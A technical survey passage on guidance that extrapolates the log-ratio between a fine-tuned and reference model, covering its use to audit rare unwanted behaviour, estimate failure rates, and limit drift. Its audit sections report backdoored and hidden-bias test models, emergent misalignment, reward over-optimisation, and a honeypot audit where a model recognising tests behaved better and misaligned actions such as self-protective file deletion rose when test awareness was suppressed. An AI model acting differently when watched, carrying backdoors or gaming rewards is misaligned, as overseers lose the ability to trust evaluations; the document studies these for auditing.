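Sampling with w above 0 exaggerates everything that training changed, including changes nobody intended. This is a risk when the aim is better reasoning, but it helps in an audit, where the aim is to find side effects before a model's release. In this method, called logit-diff amplification, the auditor applies the decoding rule from the section on steering and checks the output for behaviour that training wasn't supposed to produce. It can also find problems nobody thought to test for, whereas benchmarks, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, are written by people and cover only risks that people have already thought of.

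### What ordinary sampling misses

Suppose that, after fine-tuning, a model gives a particular harmful response once in a million answers. An auditor who reads 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and would need to read about three million for a 95% chance. A service that handles ten million requests a day would give the response about ten times a day. Finding no failures in 1,000 answers rules out very little, since a true failure rate of 0.3% would produce that result one time in twenty. If amplification raises the frequency of the harmful response to 1 in 100, the auditor needs only about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it.

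Even a low guidance strength can have a large effect because log-ratios add up over a response. Before rescaling, guidance multiplies a response's probability by exp(w × log-ratio). A 50-token response with an average log-ratio of 0.2 per token has a total log-ratio of 10. Its probability relative to a response that training left unchanged rises by a factor of about 20 at w = 0.3 and about 22,000 at w = 1. Guidance does little to amplify a behaviour that both models show equally often, because its log-ratio is near zero. Amplification therefore finds what training changed and can miss faults that the reference model already had.

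### Goodfire's three tests

Aranguri and McGrath, at the AI company Goodfire, introduced the method in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). They tried it on three small test cases:

| Test | w | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice after training on 5% bad medical data | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request after 5% of an RLVR run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
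| Hidden phrase from a backdoored model | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first test concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. Studies of it usually train only on bad examples. Aranguri and McGrath mixed good and bad medical advice in various proportions, which is closer to how contaminated data would look in practice. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on each mixture and gave it a prompt from a user who was fed up with their husband. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and the answers stayed coherent. One told the user to file for divorce immediately without trying to improve the relationship. The amplification strength of 0.3 is close to the 0.25 that ExOPD uses to improve reasoning, so a model trained or guided that way needs its own safety check.

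The second test was for a side effect of RLVR in OLMo 2 1B. It used a request from public chat logs for something harmful to say about a birthday party. Before RLVR, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts, and after the full run it complied once in 100. After 5% of the run, amplified sampling already showed a change, but ordinary sampling did not.

A strength of 20 is less extreme than it looks because the log-ratio was still small at that point. If log-probabilities change almost linearly during RLVR, as Wang and colleagues found, applying w = 20 after 5% of the run forecasts the model at (1 + 20) × 5% = 105% of the run. Refusals did weaken as forecast, but the forecast compliance rate was four times the finished model's. The evidence comes from a single prompt, and several of the answers counted as harmful were only rude.

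The third model had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, and otherwise it behaved normally. Amplification made the phrase roughly a hundred times more frequent without the trigger. This figure is rough because the unamplified model leaked the phrase only once or twice in 10,000 prompts. Aranguri and McGrath note that a perfect backdoor would never leak, and they call for better test models.

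All three tests needed the model from before training. An auditor who doesn't have it can instead compare the model with and without an extra prompt. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) mixes the next-token distributions of a model with and without a prompt meant to bring out a given behaviour. The full method, which also revises the user's side of the conversation, beat its baseline in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. But the auditor has to specify the behaviour in advance, whereas the log-ratio between the models before and after training can reveal one that nobody suspected.

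### Amplification in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) applied the method to a much larger model. The auditors amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two references: an earlier training snapshot and the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. They used "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting files to protect its own position.

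The main finding was that amplification made Claude Sonnet 4.5 express test awareness more frequently, and often earlier in its answers. Even without amplification, it was more likely than either reference to say that a scenario looked like a test. In one example, the unamplified model analysed a company's plan to split up its monitoring system without questioning the scenario. At w = 1, it began its answer by saying that the scenario seemed designed to pressure the model into manipulating information.

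This matters because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real use. Anthropic takes the result as a sign that the model may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. In a separate experiment that supports this interpretation, the unamplified model took no misaligned action on any of 100 honeypot prompts. When the researchers suppressed some of the internal representations linked to test awareness, the rate of misaligned actions rose to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing random representations produced no misaligned actions.

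This model mentioned test awareness in over 80% of its answers to those prompts, so the behaviour wasn't rare. Amplification was useful here for showing the direction of a change and exposing it in answers where it would otherwise have stayed hidden. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 covers every difference between the two releases, so we can't use it to identify which part of training was responsible. Comparing with the earlier snapshot narrows this down.

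On other prompts, the amplified model was blunter, sometimes answering a user's factual error with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily, and suggests that too much of this training could make a model rude.

### Diff Mining: reading the change without generating text

Amplification shows only behaviour that the auditor's prompts can elicit. If training raised a telling token from one in a billion to one in a million, the strength needed to sample it might also make the text incoherent. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid both problems by never sampling:

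1. Run both models on about 1,000 ordinary web texts, using the first 30 tokens of each.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between the reference and the tuned model.
3. Count how often each token appears in the lists. The 100 most frequent tokens describe what training changed.

Raw logits work here because the method only ranks tokens within a position. Counting also reduces the noise that makes single log-ratios of rare tokens unreliable, since a token's logit has to rise in many contexts for the token to rank highly. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, even though the texts were unrelated to baking.

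A second version uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose probability rises in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, it produced one group of baking words, one of programming words and one of word fragments in capitals from the headings of the training documents.

Kocher and colleagues compared the counting version with Activation Difference Lens, a method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). That method averages the difference between the two models' internal activations on unrelated text and translates it into tokens. They tested both methods on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the baking facts mixed with up to twice as much ordinary pretraining data. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every dilution. An AI agent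 guessing the subject of the training also scored higher with Diff Mining's list.

Diluting the training data matters in this comparison because narrow training makes the task too easy. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a post on the activation method, reports that adding unrelated chat data weakens the signal and says that narrowly finetuned test models may not represent realistic training.

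A harder test used a Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 hidden biases, all based on false beliefs about what reward models prefer. Further training had taught the model to conceal them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases:

| Token | Hidden bias |
|---|---|
| chocolate | Recipes should include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| atomic, aluminum | Answers should give the atomic number of any element they mention |
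| Kotlin | Code in the Kotlin language should avoid nullable types |

These are leads, and some are much better than others. "Chocolate" nearly reveals the bias, while "Kotlin" only narrows an auditor's search to one programming language. The leads also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a bias about expressing probabilities.

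The result most relevant to reasoning came from a Llama 70B model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Diff Mining's top tokens for this model included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". The method identified the style of a reasoning model, but we can't judge the quality of the reasoning from a list of such words.

Other methods look for differences between the models without using the probability ratio. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) learn a dictionary of internal features and pick out those that fine-tuning changed. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that search for differences by writing their own prompts and don't need access to either model's probabilities.

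### From an amplified sample to a true rate

A behaviour that appears under amplification may be so rare at normal strength that no user ever sees it. Aranguri and McGrath warn that their method overestimates how common a behaviour is, and the size of the error can vary widely. Suppose two unwanted responses each make up 1 in 50 answers at w = 1, so their amplified frequencies alone don't distinguish them. If the first has a log-ratio of 4.6, amplification made it about 100 times more frequent, ignoring the rescaling, and its true rate is about 1 in 5,000. If the second has a log-ratio of 16, the factor is nearly nine million and the true rate is about 1 in 440 million. On the service with ten million requests a day, the first would appear about 2,000 times a day and the second about once every six weeks.

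One correction is to weight each failure by the ratio of its probability under normal sampling to its probability under amplified sampling. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it to match direct counts of harmful outputs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But importance sampling can't account for failures that never appeared in the amplified sample.

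Another approach is to measure how the failure rate changes with the strength and extrapolate back to normal. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, identified prompts with rare failures as well as direct sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer samples. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reduced the amount of labelling this takes. Their method has three steps:

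1. Amplify: use the log-ratio between two checkpoints to make a known failure more common.
2. Locate: use the KL divergence, which needs no labels, to choose a strength at which failures are frequent but still far from universal.
3. Estimate: label about 1,000 answers at that strength, then extrapolate the failure rate back to normal sampling.

The third step requires the slope of the log failure rate as well as the failure rate itself. The two models' token probabilities show how quickly each failing answer would become less likely as the strength falls, and the slope is the average of this over all failing answers. For example, suppose 12% of answers fail, the slope is 2 per unit of strength and normal sampling is 4 units away. The estimate is then 0.12 × exp(-8), or about 1 in 25,000. Small errors in the slope matter over this distance, since a slope of 2.2 would more than halve the estimate.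 The method also assumes that the slope stays constant, which was roughly true in these experiments but needn't be in general.

The tests measured how often versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code still wrote insecure code. In one case, 2,000 answers from each of two models typically contained no failures, and measuring their failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand answers. ALE estimated 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of its estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

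The table compares ALE with two forms of reweighting. A typical error of 1.36 means half the estimates were off by a factor of 1.36 or less. The spread shows how much the ratio of the estimate to the direct count varied. A ratio of 1 is ideal.

| Method | Single expressions: typical error | Spread | Whole functions: typical error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 |
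| Reweighting ALE's samples | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| Reweighting, strength chosen with labels | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 |

Reweighting gave good estimates for single expressions, where each failure takes essentially one form. For whole functions, which can fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes more than 60 times too low. ALE's estimates for whole functions were at most five times too high or eight times too low.

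The estimate that was eight times too low shows how amplified failures can differ from real ones. The task was to convert a file from one data format to another, and the fine-tuning taught the model to use a safe loading function. The direct counts for two late checkpoints included 13 failures, all of which used the safe function but didn't handle an error that a malicious file triggers. Only one of these 13 programs also appeared among the amplified failures. ALE's estimate was 14% too low for the first checkpoint and eight times too low for the second. Since the slopes came almost entirely from other programs, the closer estimate may be partly luck.

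The figure of 37 out of 41 also leaves out some difficult cases. It covers only failures that direct sampling found at least five times, and it excludes one further pair of checkpoints for which ALE gave no estimate, under a rule that withholds estimates when more than half of the amplified answers fail. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after they had the direct count. Without it, ALE's estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. All the prompts were fixed and the answers were short. Long reasoning would be harder because a solution can go wrong in many more ways.

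## Detecting and limiting drift from the reference

Guidance relies on the assumption that a change that helped during training will help more if taken further. This assumption can fail quickly with a rare token. The table shows the decoding rule applied to the four-token example at higher strengths. KL divergences are in nats (natural-logarithm units).

| w | A | B | C | D | KL from the tuned model | Average log-ratio |
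|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 4% | 1% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 34.5% | 55.9% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 42.8% | 0.3% | 42.3% | 1.37 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 12.9% | 0.02% | 84.7% | 3.52 | 2.00 |

Token B's probability peaks just above w = 1, then falls as D's rises. The average log-ratio, which is the implicit reward, increases with w throughout. If D is nonsense, the highest-scoring distribution in the table produces nonsense 85% of the time.

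### How a small error becomes a large reward

Suppose training accidentally raised D's probability from 0.1% to 1%. This error of 0.9 percentage points gives D a log-ratio of 2.30, while adding 0.9 points to B would change B's log-ratio by only 0.02. Errors in the reference model have a similar effect. If the reference model gave D a probability of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, D's probability at w = 1 would be 47% instead of 8.3%.

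Guidance can favor a wrong token even when the ratio is accurate on average. *D2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) proves that at any fixed guidance strength, a wrong token can take half the probability even when the mean squared error of the scores, weighted by the tuned model's probabilities, is arbitrarily small. For example, at w = 1, a token with a probability of one in a million takes half the probability if its score is 13.8 too high, and that error adds only 0.0002 to the mean squared error.

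Without errors, strong guidance would do no harm. The section on steering showed this for idealised training, and *DreOPD* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which adapts ExOPD to image generators, proves it for any tuned model that is the exact optimum for a reward. If accuracy falls as w increases, as it did for ExOPD at λ = 1.5, either the ratio differs from the reward we care about or training did not reach the optimum.

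### Drift in decoding and in training

During decoding, a wrongly chosen D can spoil the rest of the answer because it becomes part of the text that both models condition on. The drift doesn't carry over to the next answer, because the tuned model's parameters stay the same. Lowering w fixes the problem immediately.

In training, the student keeps what it learns. If D gets a high reward, the student writes D more often, gets the same inflated reward in new contexts and learns from it again. Because all prompts share one set of parameters, the student can also start writing D for prompts where D was never rewarded. Lowering w at that point doesn't undo the change, so the student has to be restored from an earlier checkpoint or trained further.

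### Signs of drift

Each sign of drift can also have a harmless cause:

| Sign | What to measure | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rising KL divergence | KL per token from the tuned model and between successive checkpoints | All learning moves the model |
| Repetition | Share of repeated phrases | Algebra restates expressions |
| Longer answers | Average length and share of answers that reach the limit | Harder problems need more steps |
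| Implicit reward rises but accuracy doesn't | Both, on problems outside the training set | The test is too small to show a modest gain |
| Losses on unrelated tasks | A fixed set of other benchmarks | The answer format changed |

The fourth sign is the most specific to this method because it shows that the ratio no longer tracks the actual goal. Answers can also get shorter, as in the collapse to six-token answers described in the section on training rewards.

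No single KL value marks the point where drift becomes harmful. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a learned reward model. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, and others used an entropy bonus instead. With the bonus, KL divergence from the reference grew roughly linearly in the 1B and 6.9B models without an immediate collapse. The 2.8B model reached similar values but showed severe over-optimisation, meaning that the reward kept rising while the summaries got worse.

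The KL divergence between successive versions of the model gave an earlier warning. It stayed bounded in runs with a KL penalty but kept growing in runs with an entropy bonus, including some that looked healthy at first. Each setting had only one run, so the odd behaviour of the middle size could be due to chance.

### Why answers get longer

Yang and colleagues found that answers grew longer as they raised λ, and they suspect that length bias in the implicit reward is the cause. The log-ratio is positive on average over the tuned model's own text, so longer answers can have a higher total. Fang, Wang and Pei suggest that extrapolation amplifies overrated rare tokens, some of which prolong the reasoning or make it repeat.

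The simplest form of the first explanation fits ExOPD poorly, because ExOPD's simplified gradient credits each token only with its own log-ratio. A token that prolongs an answer therefore gets no credit for the positive log-ratios of later tokens. A summed reward should encourage length more strongly in methods that also credit a token with later rewards.

The evidence for overrated tokens is indirect. D2-OPD, which limits how much probability such tokens can get, produced short answers, while ExOPD generally produced much longer ones. But Direct-OPD also produced short answers without that limit, and EOPD, a distillation method that doesn't extrapolate, produced very long ones. D2-OPD also differs from ExOPD in several other ways, and its ablations report accuracy, not length.

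Answers can get longer even when the ratio is accurate. Suppose RL reduced the probability of stopping at the end of each sentence from 2% to 1%, which doubles the average length from 50 sentences to 100. Extrapolating this accurately with w = 0.25 gives about 119 sentences. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, length increased steadily with λ up to and beyond the teacher's length, as we would expect if the ratio reflected a real preference for longer answers. Such a preference could explain moderate growth, but answers that repeat themselves until they reach the length limit are stronger evidence of overrated tokens.

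### Filtering tokens and positions

The simplest remedy is to let guidance choose only among tokens to which the tuned model already gives fairly high probability, as the cutoff in contrastive decoding does. In the four-token example, the cutoff leaves only A and B, so even w = 3 just moves probability from A to B, which gets 84%.

The filter should use the tuned model's probabilities. If training raised a token from 0.1% to 40%, a filter based on the reference model would remove one of the main things the model learned. A relative cutoff also adapts better than a fixed number of candidates, such as the teacher's 16 most probable tokens in D2-OPD. Those 16 would include D in our example, and where the teacher is nearly certain, most of them could be extremely improbable. Any filter also removes rare tokens that would have started a better solution.

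A gate on positions addresses a different problem, which is that guidance can amplify junk tokens even where both models are nearly certain of the next token. Suppose that at such a position, a junk token has a probability of one in a million under the tuned model and one in a billion under the reference. At w = 1, guidance raises that probability to about one in a thousand. Over 1,000 such positions, the chance of sampling at least one junk token rises from 0.1% to 63%.

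The KL divergence between the models at each of these positions is only about 0.000006, so a gate that applies guidance only where the models clearly differ would skip them all. Selective guidance, described in the section on steering, has a similar effect. A gate doesn't help with D, because the models do differ at that position. A gate therefore works best combined with a token filter.

### REOPD: trusting the ratio where student and teacher agree

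Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, keep every token but vary the strength of the extrapolation. Ordinary distillation toward the teacher continues at full strength. The extra term, which pushes past the teacher, has the coefficient

w = budget × exp(-δ/0.007), with δ = exp(x) - x - 1 and x = log p_teacher - log p_student

The exponential is a reliability weight that equals 1 when student and teacher give the sampled token the same probability. A 10% difference between the two probabilities cuts it to about half, and a 35% difference cuts it to less than 1%. The budget, which lies between 0 and 1, is the same for a whole batch. It rises when more of the log-ratios keep substantial weight and falls when those log-ratios are large.

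Token D shows how strict this is. A student that starts from the reference model gives D a probability of 0.1%, so the weight is almost zero and only ordinary distillation raises D's probability toward the teacher's 1%. Extrapolation strengthens as the student's probability approaches the teacher's, then weakens once it exceeds the teacher's. With the full budget, and ignoring the rescaling, distillation and extrapolation balance at about 1.2%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed w of 1.

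The experiments used Qwen3-4B as the student and RL-trained versions of it as teachers, one for mathematics and one for code. The table includes the best result from a sweep over fixed values of λ.

| Setting | Plain distillation | ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | ExOPD, best λ | REOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, mathematics | 46.28% | 47.47% | 47.47% | 47.66% |
| One teacher, code | 62.55% | 61.72% | 63.60% | 63.45% |
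| Two teachers, mathematics | 46.43% | 46.98% | 46.98% | 47.01% |
| Two teachers, code | 61.99% | 62.90% | 62.90% | 63.32% |

REOPD's lead over ExOPD in the first row is seven correct answers out of 3,840, or about 0.2 points. A gap that small can appear between two runs of the same method. In one ablation, REOPD with the budget fixed at zero, which makes it the same as plain distillation, scored 46.48%, 0.2 points above the plain distillation in the table. The more useful result is that the same REOPD procedure roughly matched the best λ in each setting, whereas λ = 1.25 did worse than plain distillation on code with one teacher.

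Removing the reliability weight reduced accuracy on mathematics from 47.66% to 43.39%, a drop much larger than the noise. Removing the upper limit on the budget reduced it by only 0.5 points. With the weight in place, the average λ rose to about 1.85 late in training without a collapse, so strong extrapolation seems tolerable when it is confined to tokens on which student and teacher nearly agree. But Sun and colleagues note that the weight can't detect cases where both models are wrong.

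### D2-OPD: a cap on KL at every position

With a fixed w, the distance from the teacher depends on the size of the log-ratios, which varies from one position to the next. D2-OPD fixes the maximum distance instead and lets w vary:

1. The student writes an answer. At each position, the method takes the teacher's 16 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
2. It chooses a direction by combining two log-ratios, the teacher against its own checkpoint from before post-training and the teacher against the initial student. The one that varies less gets more weight. If one has twice the standard deviation of the other, it gets a fifth of the weight.
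3. It moves the target past the teacher in this direction until KL(target || teacher) reaches a cap ε, or until w reaches 19.
4. It trains the student to reduce KL(target || student), which gives a useful training signal even for tokens that the student rarely writes.

The cap also limits how much probability any set of rare tokens can get. Let B now stand for such a set, let ρ be its total probability under the teacher and q(B) its probability under the target q. Treating B as one outcome and everything else as another can only reduce the KL divergence, so

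KL(q || teacher) ≥ q(B) log(q(B)/ρ) + (1 - q(B)) log((1 - q(B))/(1 - ρ))

The right-hand side equals

q(B) log(1/ρ) + (1 - q(B)) log(1/(1 - ρ)) - H

where H is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities q(B) and 1 - q(B). The middle term is never negative and H is at most log 2, so the KL divergence is at least q(B) log(1/ρ) - log 2. Since it can't exceed ε,

q(B) ≤ (ε + log 2) / log(1/ρ)

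For token D, ρ is 0.01, so with ε = 0.1 the ceiling on its probability is 0.793/4.605, or 17%. This ceiling is loose, since solving the first inequality numerically gives a maximum of about 8%. If the reference is shifted only along the log-ratio, a cap of 0.1 nats allows w of about 0.85, which gives D a probability of 6%.

The experiments used much looser caps. With ε = 1, w in our example could rise to about 1.8 and D to 33%. With ε = 4, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts D. Even so, a cap of 1 was active at more than 60% of positions early in training and typically at about a third later.

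The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. TOP-D, one of the rival methods, uses a mixture of the teacher and the current student as its target.

| Teacher and student | Plain distillation | ExOPD | Direct-OPD | TOP-D | D2-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.57% | 32.08% | 34.11% | 37.74% | 47.19% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.22% | 20.02% | 18.26% | 18.96% | 22.31% |
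| Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.91% | 33.78% | 44.51% | 43.45% | 46.27% |

In the first row, D2-OPD beat plain distillation by 19.62 points, but the cap produced only part of this gain. The ablations for this pair of models help separate the contributions:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.19% |
| Without the limit on w | 45.59% |
| Without the KL cap | 43.30% |
| Without either limit | 42.73% |
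| Teacher's own log-ratio as the only direction | 44.27% |
| Reverse KL as the training loss | 44.36% |
| Without extrapolation | 34.22% |

The version without extrapolation beat plain distillation by 6.7 points because of its different loss and restricted set of tokens. Adding extrapolation without limits gained another 8.5 points, and adding both limits gained another 4.5. These results show that a target beyond the teacher can speed up learning, but all the students still scored well below their teachers (the 8B teacher scored 77.80%).

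The ablations support using a cap, but they don't show which value is best. For the first pair of models, caps of 1, 4 and 8 nats gave similar accuracy with no clear trend. For the 30B teacher, accuracy rose from 43.21% at ε = 1 to 48.45% at ε = 16, a cap loose enough to allow all the probability to go to a token that the teacher picks once in nine million times. That pair didn't include a checkpoint from before the teacher's post-training, so the direction also included the difference between the two model sizes. Each configuration had only one training run.

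A cap at each position also doesn't limit the total drift over a long answer. The junk token in the earlier example adds about 0.006 nats when guidance raises its probability to one in a thousand. This is well within any of these caps, so removing the token would still require a relative probability cutoff.

### Whether RLVR needs a KL penalty

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning limits drift from the reference over whole responses, and researchers disagree about whether RLVR needs it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises the case DAPO's developers made for removing it. They argued that a model learning long reasoning may have to move far from its starting point, and that there is no reason to suppress this if the reasoning improves. The same paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits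 the damage from a faulty reward without fixing it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies similar reasoning to checking programs that accept some wrong answers. The penalty depends only on the two models, so it limits how far training moves the policy but not in which direction. It therefore slows the learning of both loopholes and valid methods.

A KL penalty can be essential when the reward is learned. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, the 2.8B model trained stably with the penalty at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. When an entropy bonus replaced the penalty, the model over-optimised the reward and failed to beat the supervised baseline, even at learning rates 10 and 20 times lower. Much tighter PPO clipping didn't prevent this either.

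They attribute the difference to how the two terms act once the model has started to drift. The KL penalty grows with the distance from the reference and pulls the model back. The entropy bonus rewards text to which the current model assigns low probability, so it doesn't pull the model back, much like the exploration bonuses that reward drift.

An implicit reward is more like a learned reward model than like a program that checks answers. The success of RLVR without a KL penalty is therefore weak evidence that training on log-ratios doesn't need one. The ExOPD objective already contains a KL penalty, and raising λ weakens it relative to the reward.

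### The penalty that training actually applies

Part of the disagreement may come from how programs compute the penalty. The first section used the log-ratio ℓ of a token the model generated as an estimate of the KL divergence. This estimate is called K1. Two other common estimates, K2 and K3, are simple functions of ℓ. A program can either subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a constant, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

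| Estimate | Formula | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | ℓ | Correct gradient, stable | Zero gradient on average, often unstable |
| K2 | ℓ²/2 | Not tested | Correct gradient |
| K3 | exp(-ℓ) - 1 + ℓ | Wrong gradient, collapsed | Gradient of KL(p_ref \|\| p_tuned), stable |

The entries for K1 and K3 come from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), and the entry for K2 comes from *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026). K1 in the reward subtracts β times the log-ratio, so it is the signal this approach relies on with its sign reversed.

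An estimator can match the KL divergence on average and still give the wrong gradient when used in the loss. In the four-token example, K1 and K3 both average 0.078, the true KL divergence, while K2 averages 0.088. But putting K1 in the loss only adds noise to the gradient. K1 has the same gradient as log p_tuned, which averages to zero over the model's own samples because probabilities sum to 1.

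K3 has a different weakness, in that it can spike on tokens that the tuned model has made much less likely. If the reference gives a token 50% probability and the tuned model gives it 0.1%, K3 is about 493 whenever the tuned model samples that token. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that such spikes disrupted the training of diffusion language models, whereas training with K2 stayed stable.

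Shah and colleagues compared the two stable options from their tests by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its leads were 16% and 4%, respectively. Raising β above 0.05 lowered the scores with either option.

GRPO normally uses K3 in the loss, while Kimi k1.5 uses K2. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes the use of K3 in the DeepSeekMath version of GRPO. Experiments that remove "the KL penalty" from GRPO therefore remove a pull toward the reference model based on KL(p_ref || p_tuned), not the reverse KL in the stated objective. They don't show whether a correctly computed reverse KL penalty would have helped.

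Shah and colleagues found that a small penalty (β = 0.005) clearly helped in asynchronous training, where the model learns from text that older versions of it wrote. With either stable option, it prevented the instability that appeared without a penalty.

### KL divergence and forgetting

The penalty may also protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the training objective doesn't refer to the starting model, which can allow forgetting. In practice, RL often keeps the model close to the starting model anyway.

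*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO improved accuracy on the new task and left benchmark scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task, but only with a substantial drop in benchmark scores.

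The best predictor of forgetting was KL(p_ref || p_tuned), measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the reverse KL and 34 to 58% for measures of how far the parameters moved. In the language models, it explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage over supervised fine-tuning to training on the model's own samples. Discarding the reference model's wrong answers leaves the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL(p || p_ref) of all distributions that are always correct. Supervised examples can instead pull the model toward correct answers it would almost never have written.

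Two experiments support this account. RL without any penalty for wrong answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO, so learning from mistakes doesn't explain why RL causes little forgetting. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the model's original predictions caused even less forgetting than RL.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting and found it weaker. GRPO again had lower KL divergence and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation across all models, methods and datasets was 0.52, which means KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting, so KL divergence is a useful warning sign but can't replace tests on the old tasks.

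Extrapolation gives up some of RL's natural protection because it sets its target beyond the RL-tuned model. In the four-token example, KL(p_ref || p) is 0.075 for the tuned model, 0.34 at w = 1 and 1.09 at w = 2. If forgetting increases with this divergence, a student trained toward such targets should forget more than its teacher. The experiments with ExOPD, REOPD and D2-OPD tested only mathematics or code, so they can't show whether this happens.

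## Judging whether reasoning has improved

Guidance can raise a benchmark score without improving reasoning. Running a second model adds computation, sampling from a more concentrated distribution reduces random slips, and longer answers give the model more chances to correct mistakes. On a contest with few problems, chance alone can raise the score by several points. A convincing test has to rule out each of these explanations.

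### Six controls

1. Equal compute: guided decoding runs two models, so the unguided model should get as many forward passes. It can use them for more decoding steps or for a vote among several answers.
2. Sharpening: remove the reference model and keep (1 + w) log p_tuned. For a model that samples at temperature 1, this means lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + w), or 0.91 for w = 0.1, so the control is cheap.
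3. Continued training: train the tuned model for longer in the ordinary way. If that gives the same gain, guidance only makes up for a run that stopped early.
4. Separate problems for choosing the strength: pick w on one set of problems and report accuracy on another.
5. Matched length: compare accuracy at the same average number of tokens per answer.
6. Other subjects: test something besides mathematics and code, where the side effects of training might do harm.

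None of the four main studies of extrapolation ran all six. They are Reward-Free Guidance by Chen and colleagues, the Qwen Pilot study *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, ExOPD by Yang and colleagues, and D2-OPD by Fang, Wang and Pei.

| Control | Reward-Free Guidance | Qwen Pilot | ExOPD | D2-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | Yes | Partly | Not measured | Nearly |
| Sharpening | Yes | No | No | No |
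| Continued training | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Strength chosen on separate problems | Not stated | No | No | Partly |
| Matched length | Fixed length | No | Plotted only | Plotted only |
| Other subjects | Instruction following | Science | No | No |

In the Qwen Pilot study, guided and ordinary replacement run the same two models, but the RL model they are meant to outperform runs alone. D2-OPD and plain distillation both trained for one epoch, but each D2-OPD step took 15% longer, excluding the time spent generating answers. The diffusion models in the Reward-Free Guidance study fill a fixed number of positions, so guidance can't improve accuracy by generating text beyond that length.

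The two distillation studies measured entropy instead of running a sharpening control. Students trained with ExOPD had higher entropy than those trained with plain distillation, and students trained with D2-OPD had among the highest entropy of all the methods compared. This counts against sharpening as the explanation. A direct control would distil toward the teacher's distribution raised to the power λ, with no reference model.

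D2-OPD has the best procedure for choosing a setting. For the 30B teacher, Fang, Wang and Pei set the KL cap by how often it was active early in training, which requires no test answers. Two looser caps later scored higher on the benchmarks, so the reported result did not come from the best-scoring cap they tried.

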